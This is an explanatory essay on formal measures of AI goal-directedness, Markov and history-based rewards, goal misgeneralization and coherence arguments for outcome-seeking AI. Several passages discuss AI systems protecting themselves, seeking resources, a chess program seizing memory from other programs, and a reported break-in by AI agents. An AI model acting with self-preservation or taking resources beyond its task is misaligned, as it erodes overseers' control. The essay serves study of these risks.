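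The "best" way to predict a system can mean the one that takes the observer the least work. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually quicker to ask what we would play if we wanted to win. "Best" can also mean the shortest program that predicts the system's behaviour. In this second sense, a system is goal-directed if that program works by treating the system as a maximiser. For example, one program predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, assigns utility 1 to the actual results of the twitching and 0 to everything else, and works out which behaviour has the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Which program is shortest can depend on the programming language, but changing the language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount.

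The reply adds that we should expect most systems that meet this standard to protect themselves and seek resources. If we know a system's utility function better than its exact behaviour, we can predict what it will do by imagining what we would do with its goal, and we would want to stay switched on. The reply also claims that most systems more intelligent than us will meet the standard, but defers the argument for this.

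Shah objected that the account proves too much. Some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by treating them as having goals, but they shouldn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The reply was that a mouse also has goals without being dangerous, and that a system is more dangerous the more powerful the optimiser described by our best model of it. Shah's objection is strongest against the version that depends on the observer's knowledge, and weaker against the version based on a system's shortest description, because the length of that description doesn't depend on what the observer knows.

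Another reader pointed out that to find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a proposed AI system, we have to work out how the system would behave and compare this with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably just check whether the system deceives people. Shah saw no conflict between the proposal and his post, because he wanted arguments about AI risk to start from goal-directedness, and the proposal was an account of goal-directedness.

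### Why the simplest explanation may get the goal wrong

Even if a system has a goal, we may not be able to identify it by favoring simple explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) studies the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. People make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

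Any reward function fits any policy if we choose the right planner, for example one that produces π whatever the reward. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. But three useless pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise
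- a planner that always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the rewards in the previous pair made negative

The middle pair is Shah's construction with states in place of histories.

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits π. A short extra instruction runs its planner on its reward to produce π, and another turns π into any of the three useless pairs. So each useless pair has a program at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits π.

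A similar argument shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does −R paired with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. On the on/off machine, an agent that always finishes with a 1 could want a 1 and be good at getting it, or hate a 1 and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. More observations won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy.

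These results require a "reasonable" programming language, in which the short instructions are in fact short, because somebody could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program and every other pair a very long one. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the pair we would consider correct for a human is more complicated than the useless ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what each person will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the correct pair must contain judgements that the behaviour doesn't supply.

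The shortest program for predicting a chess player's moves may well contain the goal of winning and a search for good moves, so the result doesn't show that a description without goals is always shortest. But we can add a line to this program that presents its output as a useless pair of planner and reward, and the lengths differ too little for us to tell which pair is right. To identify a goal, we need assumptions about how the agent plans, and we can't get these from observation alone. The paper calls them normative because making them means taking a view on which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

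### Agents and devices

Measures of goal-directedness make this assumption explicit. *Agents and Devices* compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* responds directly to its inputs, while an *agent* acts to achieve a goal, with occasional errors. Let M_g be the average probability that the possible agents give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each agent was beforehand, and let M_d be the same for devices. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, then

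P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If we weight both utility functions and lookup-table devices by simplicity, Shah's construction gives the utility functions no advantage. A utility function that only rewards following a lookup table has to contain the table, so its initial weight is no greater than that of the device that follows the table.

The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its last move, and an agent could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each explanation's probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation:

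| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is about 900 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The slow one still counts as an agent, because a device would be unlikely to reach a distant balloon by accident, even by a clumsy route. The random one has a 92% probability of being a device.

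These verdicts depend on which explanations are considered. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation scored 64.5. The agent explanation scored 30.3 if agents could change goals and 92.1 if they couldn't, so the triangle counted as an agent under the first assumption and a device under the second.

The theory in *Agents and Devices* lets utility depend on the full action-observation history, but in the experiments it depends only on the triangle's position. When utility can depend on the full history, the weights have to prevent the trivial result. One natural choice lets devices run any program, including one that plans, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planning program. If we instead penalise devices for the time they take to run, but not agents for the time they take to plan, nearly everything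 may look like an agent. *Agents and Devices* suggests correcting this by doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that restricts the goal domain instead. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the extent to which a utility function predicts an agent's actions better than random guessing. In a Markov decision process, we can write it as

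MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(a) − ln (1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions available. The policy π_β models an agent that pursues U imperfectly. For a single decision, it is the Boltzmann chooser from the Pac-Man example, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βU). Its choices are random when β = 0 and nearly perfect when β is large. We pick the β for which π_β best predicts the real agent's actions.

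Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards some cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

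A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. This is again the ambiguity between a reward and its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such mice a negative score, which would mean assuming that agents usually try to get what they want.

If we don't know the utility function, we can choose some variables and take the highest MEG for any utility function of those variables. On the on/off machine with T = 3, two fixed sequences of actions then score as follows:

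| What utility may depend on | off, 0, 1 | on, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| All screens | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Buttons pressed | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The highest possible score for three choices is 3 ln 2 = 2.08. If utility may depend on the buttons, both sequences reach it, as does every deterministic policy. If utility may depend only on the screens, no utility function can predict which dead buttons the agent presses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the agent's actions out of the goal domain to avoid the triviality objection. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell us little. Leaving actions out doesn't work if the environment records them, for example if the dead buttons light up when pressed.

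The experiments used utility functions over positions on a small grid with a cliff. An optimal agent's MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 when there was one goal square to 18.9 when there were four. The highest MEG the algorithm found for any utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its route better than the true one did. The agent therefore scored as strongly goal-directed, but toward a narrower goal than its real one.

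### Later criticism and newer measures

The risk of inferring too narrow a goal is an example of the problem of granularity described in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. MEG can't settle which goal is right by itself, because allowing utility to depend on more variables never lowers the highest score. In the table above, the sequence "on, 0, 1" fits a goal about all the screens better than a goal about the last one, although the agent may not have cared about the 0.

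Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) had already proved that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one. But a measure can depend on our assumptions and still be useful. Once we fix the goal domain and the model of planning, the mouse can score high or low, and we can test the goal we inferred by moving the cheese.

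Another way to avoid guessing the goal is to give the system one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities on a task:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A model's goal-directedness is 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower when random choices would produce one of 15 cm and its measuring skills would allow 17 cm. The researchers estimated the models' abilities from separate subtasks and found that most models they tested in early 2025 were not fully goal-directed. Models often measured blocks too few times when measuring was only part of a larger task. The goal domain is the score on the assigned task, so the measure can show how hard a model tries but not what it would pursue without instructions.

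*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the network. The agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to reach a goal square on grids of various sizes. Its moves became less accurate as the grids became larger and had more walls, which could reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. On grids with a key but no door, where the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

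The researchers then trained *probes*, small models that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly made sense given that map. This kind of evidence can help with Mindermann and Armstrong's problem. If an agent walks the wrong way because its internal map is wrong, we can attribute the mistake to its beliefs instead of inventing a strange goal that its route happens to serve. But the evidence doesn't settle the goal domain, because a network that represents the goal square might value either standing on it or having taken a sensible route there, and both goals would require the same map.

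## Rewards that depend on history in reinforcement learning

The reward that developers use to train a network is one clue to what it values. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action. This seems to restrict goal domains in a way that should exclude Shah's construction.

### One task of each kind

In a simplified version of the mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent moves around a map that has a gold mine, a platinum mine and a market. Suppose first that the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it arrives at the market. This reward is Markov because it depends only on the agent's position.

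Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving with gold, 1.1 for arriving with platinum, and 0 for arriving empty-handed. If the state records only the agent's position, this reward is non-Markov, because the agent is on the same square in all three cases and the reward depends on its past.

### Why the Markov property doesn't remove triviality

Shah's construction also works with states instead of histories, as one of Mindermann and Armstrong's useless pairs showed. Let π be a deterministic policy that is *stationary*, meaning its action depends only on the current state. Suppose the reward is 1 for taking the action π prescribes and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov, and π earns the maximum at every step. Skalse and Abate (2024) use almost the same reward in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* to show that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some Markov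 reward.

On the on/off machine with T = 3, stationary policies can produce six of the eight action sequences, and a reward of this kind can make any one of the six strictly best. The exceptions are "off, 0, 1" and "off, 1, 0". In both, the screen is dark at the last two steps, so an agent with a stationary policy has to press the same button twice. No Markov reward can make either exception strictly best, because an agent that gets more reward for pressing 0 in the dark than for pressing 1 should press 0 both times.

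Even these exceptions disappear if the state includes the step number. The Markov property rules out only behaviour that requires remembering something the state doesn't include. To stop the dead buttons from mattering, we need a different restriction, that the reward may depend on the screen but not on the action.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

It is easy to make one chosen policy optimal, but a designer may want more than that. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind and wants to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. They consider three kinds of task:

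- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal and better than every other policy
- a partial ordering of policies, which says that some are better than others
- a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else the subgoal within twenty"

For each kind, they proved that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the first result as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because an environment with only one state has none.)

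Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. We can picture it as a light that alternates between red and green whatever the agent does, while the agent presses button 1 or button 2. Alice accepts any policy that presses one button on red and the other on green. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted reward from pressing each button on red, and y₁ and y₂ the same for green:

| Button on red | Button on green | Acceptable? | Total reward |
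|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| 1 | 1 | no | x₁ + y₁ |
| 2 | 2 | no | x₂ + y₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂. The two unacceptable ones earn the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The same argument showed earlier that no sum of yearly values could represent the author who wants readers in both years. A more everyday task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

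Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. If Alice knows the environment exactly, an efficient algorithm will either find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

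### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one. They study three classes of task.

In the first case, the agent has several rewards to balance. A single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate expected totals. Byrnes's agent, for example, cares about paperclips and human control. If its score for each is an expected total of Markov rewards, one Markov reward can express a weighted average of the two. Except in degenerate cases, it can't express "as many paperclips as possible, subject to a minimum for human control", or a strict priority for control.

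The second class involves aversion to risk. Suppose an agent values its total winnings at their square root, and can take either 5 for certain or a 50% chance of 11:

| Winnings so far | Value of taking 5 | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½√11 = 1.66 | take 5 |
| 100 | √105 = 10.25 | ½(√100 + √111) = 10.27 | gamble |

If the state doesn't include the agent's winnings, no Markov reward can require different choices in the two rows. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all infinite histories in the same order, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point, so one total can't be the square root of the other. They note that this can fail if we consider only histories possible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where paths never meet, we can transform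 the totals however we like. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is also weak under this condition.

Tasks in the third class concern what the agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, we can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But no ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, because whether the agent can return from a given state depends on the environment.

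### The fifth axiom

These examples show that a Markov reward can't express some preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express.

They start with preferences over lotteries on action-observation histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function u represents them. We can then reward each new step t after a history h by the amount it adds:

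r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A be the history in which step t comes first and A follows. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between these two gambles:

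- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step t. In terms of utility, the axiom says

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

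u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The mining task fails the test. Let t be collecting gold, A going to the market, and B waiting. Without gold, A and B are both worth 0, so the right-hand side of the axiom is 0 whatever γ(t) is. With gold, A is worth more than B, so the left-hand side is not 0.

The original axiom lets the discount vary from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts it to the more common case of a fixed discount.

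The axioms also separate goals that need a longer memory from goals that no memory would help with:

| Goal | Axiom it violates | Would more memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| Press different buttons on red and green | fifth | yes: remember the last button |
| Bring ore to the market | fifth | yes: remember the ore |
| Maximise the expected square root of total winnings | fifth | yes: remember the total |
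| Make the most paperclips, with a minimum expected score for control | Independence | no |
| Give safety strict priority | Continuity | no |

Requiring a minimum expected score violates Independence. Suppose the minimum for control is 0.5. Plan A makes 5 paperclips and scores 0.5, while plan B makes 10 but scores 0.4, so the agent prefers A. An equal mixture of A and plan C, which makes no paperclips and scores 1, makes 2.5 paperclips on average and scores 0.75. An equal mixture of B and C makes 5 on average and scores 0.7. Both mixtures meet the minimum, so the agent prefers the one with B. No utility function over histories represents this pattern, however detailed the histories are.

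Strict priority is easier to accommodate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops Continuity but keeps the other three axioms, together with a condition that past events don't affect preferences about the future. The reward is then a list of numbers, and the agent compares expected totals for the first number, using the second only to break ties. In the earlier example, the agent was 95% sure that an act worth 10 was permitted. An agent that put obeying the rule first would instead refuse that act and take the clearly permitted one worth 9. The drawback is that any difference in the first number's expected total, however small, outweighs everything else.

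We can also use several Markov rewards and require a minimum of each. For the red and green lights, one reward could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2, and Alice could require enough of both. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of this kind picks out exactly that set. This helps Alice specify the policies she wants, but if we allow every such combination, we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it satisfies some combination.

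### Reward machines and state augmentation

A *reward machine* supplies the memory that a non-Markov reward needs. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it by four parts: a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule for changing state when certain events occur, and a rule for paying rewards. A reward machine for the simplified mining task looks like this:

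| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ore | collects gold | gold | 0 |
| no ore | collects platinum | platinum | 0 |
| no ore | reaches market | no ore | 0 |
| gold | reaches market | finished | 1 |
| platinum | reaches market | finished | 1.1 |

If we add the memory to the agent's position and call the pair the state, the reward becomes Markov. This is *state augmentation*, and it lets developers use standard algorithms on tasks those algorithms couldn't otherwise handle. It also works for the red and green lights. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar pair of alternating states to prove that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't. For the risk-averse gambler, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) shows that policies likewise become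 Markov once the state includes the total reward so far.

In the extreme case, we can add the whole history to the state. Every utility function over histories then becomes a Markov reward, including the ones Shah used. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for rewards given to a complete sequence, such as when developers score a language model's whole transcript. The score splits into a reward for each step, provided that two different beginnings of a sequence never lead to the same state.

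So calling a reward Markov means little until we know what counts as a state. If we fix the state in advance, the theorems above can exclude preferences that satisfy the original four axioms, but if we can enlarge it whenever a task doesn't fit, they exclude only preferences that violate those axioms.

Goals still differ in how much memory they need. The author who wants readers in each of the next thousand years needed a thousand-year sliding window. But if the state includes the date, a reward machine needs only two memory states: "somebody has read the book every year so far" and "the chain is broken". An arbitrary utility function over histories does not allow this reduction. With T = 10, there are 1,023 histories after which the agent on the on/off machine might have to act, and Shah's construction may need to distinguish all of them. Abel and colleagues give the rapid growth in the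 number of histories as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences over full histories and looks for a smaller state that can replace the history.

The result also depends on what the memory records. If the state of the on/off machine includes every earlier screen, rewards on final states favour "on" as often as goals over observation histories do. If it also includes every button press, the rewards split evenly between "on" and "off", as goals over action-observation histories do. Adding to the state therefore changes which goals we are counting, and so which swaps of their values satisfy the closure condition.

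### From the reward to the learned goal

These theorems show which policies would earn the most reward, but a trained network does not necessarily value its reward, as Turner pointed out when he criticised his own theorems.

He had made the argument at length in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". In simple policy-gradient training, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

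R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

where R is the reward the agent earned after taking action a in state s. The second factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish, and those are probably about rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But the training hasn't strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it.

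The natural reply is that some common algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, so with enough training the robot should do whatever earns the most reward, including pressing the button itself. In an earlier exchange with Ngo, Turner had used these convergence results to defend studying optimal policies. He acknowledged that the proofs cover only tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state, and that nobody uses those for demanding tasks. Ngo answered that almost none of these guarantees carry over to neural networks, and that optimal behaviour in a realistic world is too complicated to tell us much. He suggested that the best possible brain for human reproduction would have vast knowledge from birth, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to disagree with Ngo.

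The guarantees also typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so they cover the robot only if it presses the button many times during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) adds that the guarantees for methods that learn without a model of the world assume a Markov decision process, and that often only simulations meet this assumption. The reply therefore shows that training can produce an agent that acts as if it wanted reward, if the agent discovers how to get reward directly and training reinforces this, but not that a given training run will do so.

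Even perfect performance in training does not show which goal an agent has learned. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent could still run and jump competently, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. The experiment is now several years old and used networks that are tiny by current standards.

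The reward depended on touching the coin, but the agent seems to have learned something else that had always led it to the coin in training. It may have learned to reach the end of the level, which is a goal about states, or just to keep moving right, which is closer to a goal about actions.

The same thing could happen on the on/off machine. Suppose training rewards the agent for finishing with a 1 on the screen, and it learns to press 1 at the last step. Somebody then swaps the wires behind the two digit buttons, and the agent can see this. If the agent wants a 1 on the screen, it will press 0, but if it wants to press the 1 button, it will press 1 and finish with a 0. In both cases, the training reward was a Markov reward on the screen.

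## Arguments that capable AI systems will have outcome goals

An agent that wants a 1 on the screen has an outcome goal, while an agent that wants to press the 1 button doesn't. Both can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so anyone who expects capable AI systems to have outcome goals needs a reason other than the axioms.

### Repairing inconsistent preferences

Grace argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can still make some behaviour more likely. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

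1. AI systems will probably have something like preferences, and some of these will conflict.
2. A system with conflicting preferences wastes things it values.
3. This waste gives the system a reason to repair its preferences, gives its makers a reason to repair them, and gives more consistent rivals an advantage.
4. A repaired system will usually want much the same things as before, but pursue them with less waste.
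5. So pressure towards consistency is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 deal. If the assistant just wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though its behavior fits a utility function over histories that favors exactly this series of purchases.

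Grace's argument therefore depends on what happens inside the agent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree on where to go.

Ngo replied to Grace that nobody can yet say what these internal preferences are in a real system. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take too much damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide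 whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could help with that, but thought designing an AI system was more like designing the liver. Parts of a system could still conflict, as the couple do, but if Ngo is right, we can't yet measure the conflict or predict how the system will resolve it.

### Consistency about what?

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15. It might buy a red ball for 15 blue balls and sell it for 10, losing 5. Grace expects such an agent to settle on a value of around 12, rather than develop a new, unrelated desire. But she accepts that an agent that values red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days has no inconsistency to fix. If it buys on Tuesday and sells on Wednesday, it has given up 5 blue balls to own a red one on a Tuesday, which is what it wanted.

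An agent can therefore make its preferences consistent without changing what they are about. On the on/off machine, suppose an agent switches the machine off and has circular preferences among three ways of pressing the dead buttons. It can fix this by ranking the three ways, and it will still care only about dead buttons. Similarly, an agent with circular preferences among the three final screens will end up with a ranking of screens.

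Grace's argument from consistency to outcome goals depends mainly on the assumption that AI systems will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about what people will build.

The preferences of an AI system's makers can also push it towards outcome goals. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you have wasted $2. Grace points out that you then have a reason to change the system, even though its own preferences are consistent.

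In the same discussion, Grace distinguished *weakly* having goals, or having some sort of drive towards something at least some of the time, from *strongly* having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments give a weakly goal-directed system some reason to become strongly goal-directed. He and Grace agreed that the gap in the argument is the earlier step, from being intelligent to weakly having goals. Shah doubted that step, and thought it questionable whether GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace's example of a system with a weak goal is one that takes some aspect of outcomes into account when it decides, so the part of the argument they agreed on starts from a system that already cares about outcomes to some extent.

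An agent might care partly about outcomes and partly about other things. According to *Is strong coherence anti natural*, the coherent parts of such an agent will prevail over the rest, because they achieve their purpose more efficiently than the other parts hinder it. A commenter on Shah's post suggested something similar, and Shah replied that proving it would require some assumption about the other parts. For instance, a part of the agent that is good at reaching outcomes needn't displace a firm rule against lying, because the rule isn't an inefficient attempt to reach an outcome.

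*Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses mammals as a counterexample. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. Selection for a single result produced many separate values, and the post argues that pressure to avoid wasteful choices shapes these values without permanently fixing them. This is evidence against expecting one simple goal, but weaker evidence against outcome goals, because an animal that values its friends usually cares what happens to them.

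The pressure toward coherence may also be weak. Grace notes that people still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that this is weak evidence about machines, because they might be much easier to repair. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, always want to reform.

### Training that grades results

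Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different argument in a comment under Shah's post, written after AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. He returned to the agent that trades fruit in a circle and loses three cents. His argument has three steps:

1. Developers train AI systems with reinforcement learning that grades later results.
2. An agent that goes in circles wastes money or energy, so it gets worse grades.
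3. Training therefore removes the circular behaviour, along with any preference over histories that would support it.

Yudkowsky thinks evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. He thinks reinforcement learning would "crush out" a preference that places infinite value on histories full of circular trades, even though an agent with that preference can be described. On this view, Shah's objection is about agents that training would never produce. Yudkowsky offered the Hugging Face break-in as a practical example, though what it shows about the agents' aims is a separate question.

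Whether training removes the circle depends on what it grades. Suppose that an agent starts with an apple and can either keep it or make the three trades:

| What training grades | Keeps the apple | Trades in a circle | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and money at the end | apple, no loss | apple, 3 cents lost | discourages the circle |
| Fruit at the end | apple | apple | none |
| Number of trades | 0 | 3 | encourages the circle |

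Yudkowsky's argument works for the top row, and it should also work in many real tasks, where wasted steps use up time the agent could have spent getting better results. But training on results can't remove a preference that never affects the result. If training on the on/off machine rewards only a final 1, "on, 0, 1" and "on, 1, 1" get the same reward. An agent that prefers a 0 in the middle can keep this preference, and might later act on it in a situation where it does affect the result.

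Step 3 is also an inference from behaviour to preferences and, as with the CoinRun agent, good behaviour in training can have more than one explanation. An agent may avoid wasteful trades because it prefers having more money, or because it has learned to refuse trades that return it to where it began.

Training on results can favour taking resources without giving the system any goal about them. One commenter imagines a chess program that searches so widely early in the game that its computer runs out of memory, and the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training strengthens the habit. It has taken memory from the other programs without representing them at all. We would predict this behaviour from how training grades the program and how the computer manages memory, and a utility function over chess positions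 wouldn't help us predict it.

### The argument needs two parts

Another commenter answered Yudkowsky by dividing the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will show the dangerous convergent behaviour, such as acquiring resources. The second claim doesn't establish the first. An agent could, for example, want to avoid all planning and act at random, and it would plan less as it became more competent at satisfying that desire.

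The commenter read Yudkowsky as giving a legitimate argument for Part 1. Developers already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, determines the reward. Partly for this reason, the commenter strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees it, and the commenter thinks this leaves an important opening for alignment research. Byrnes's proposal for an agent that also cares about human control depends on there being no such guarantee.

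A third participant thought this defined "coherence arguments" too narrowly, since people use the term for a wide range of reasoning that includes Yudkowsky's. The commenter replied that a prediction about how developers will train AI systems differs in kind from the claim that agents effective at reaching outcomes will act like utility maximisers. What we call the two claims matters less than the different evidence they need. We can check the claim about effective agents mathematically once we have defined the terms, but the prediction could turn out false if developers changed their methods.

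As other support for Part 1, the commenter listed careless developers and a race in which safer designs lose out, and noted that each has its own counterarguments. Kosoy's case for building goal-directed defences offers further support, since she thought that the long-term planning they would need is almost by definition goal-directed.

Shah replied that Google Maps can plan without pursuing resources or its own survival, and that a general system might likewise find plans for people to carry out. Kosoy didn't accept the comparison, because Google Maps works within a model of the world it was given, while a generally intelligent system would build its own and discover that resources are useful. She also thought it made little difference who carried out the plan. People who follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the system, and people who can understand it might as well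 let the system carry it out.

Kosoy's point about execution shows that a planner can be dangerous without acting directly, but not that it will have goals of its own. A system can learn that resources are useful for a plan and still choose plans based on its user's request, including any limits on how to achieve it.

### A classroom stock market

The commenter who divided the argument in two illustrated it with a play stock market run by teenagers. The teenagers want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 and 666, and don't care how much pretend money they finish with. The market would be full of easy opportunities to make money that nobody takes, so a theory that assumes traders want money would fail.

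Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders with more coherent methods. Suppose each share pays out 50 at the end of the day, and a pupil with 1,000 keeps buying at 69 to hold the price there. Each purchase loses 19. After 50 purchases, the pupil has 50 left and can't afford another share. Whoever sold those shares at 69 has gained 950, so even one pupil who wants money could come to dominate the market.

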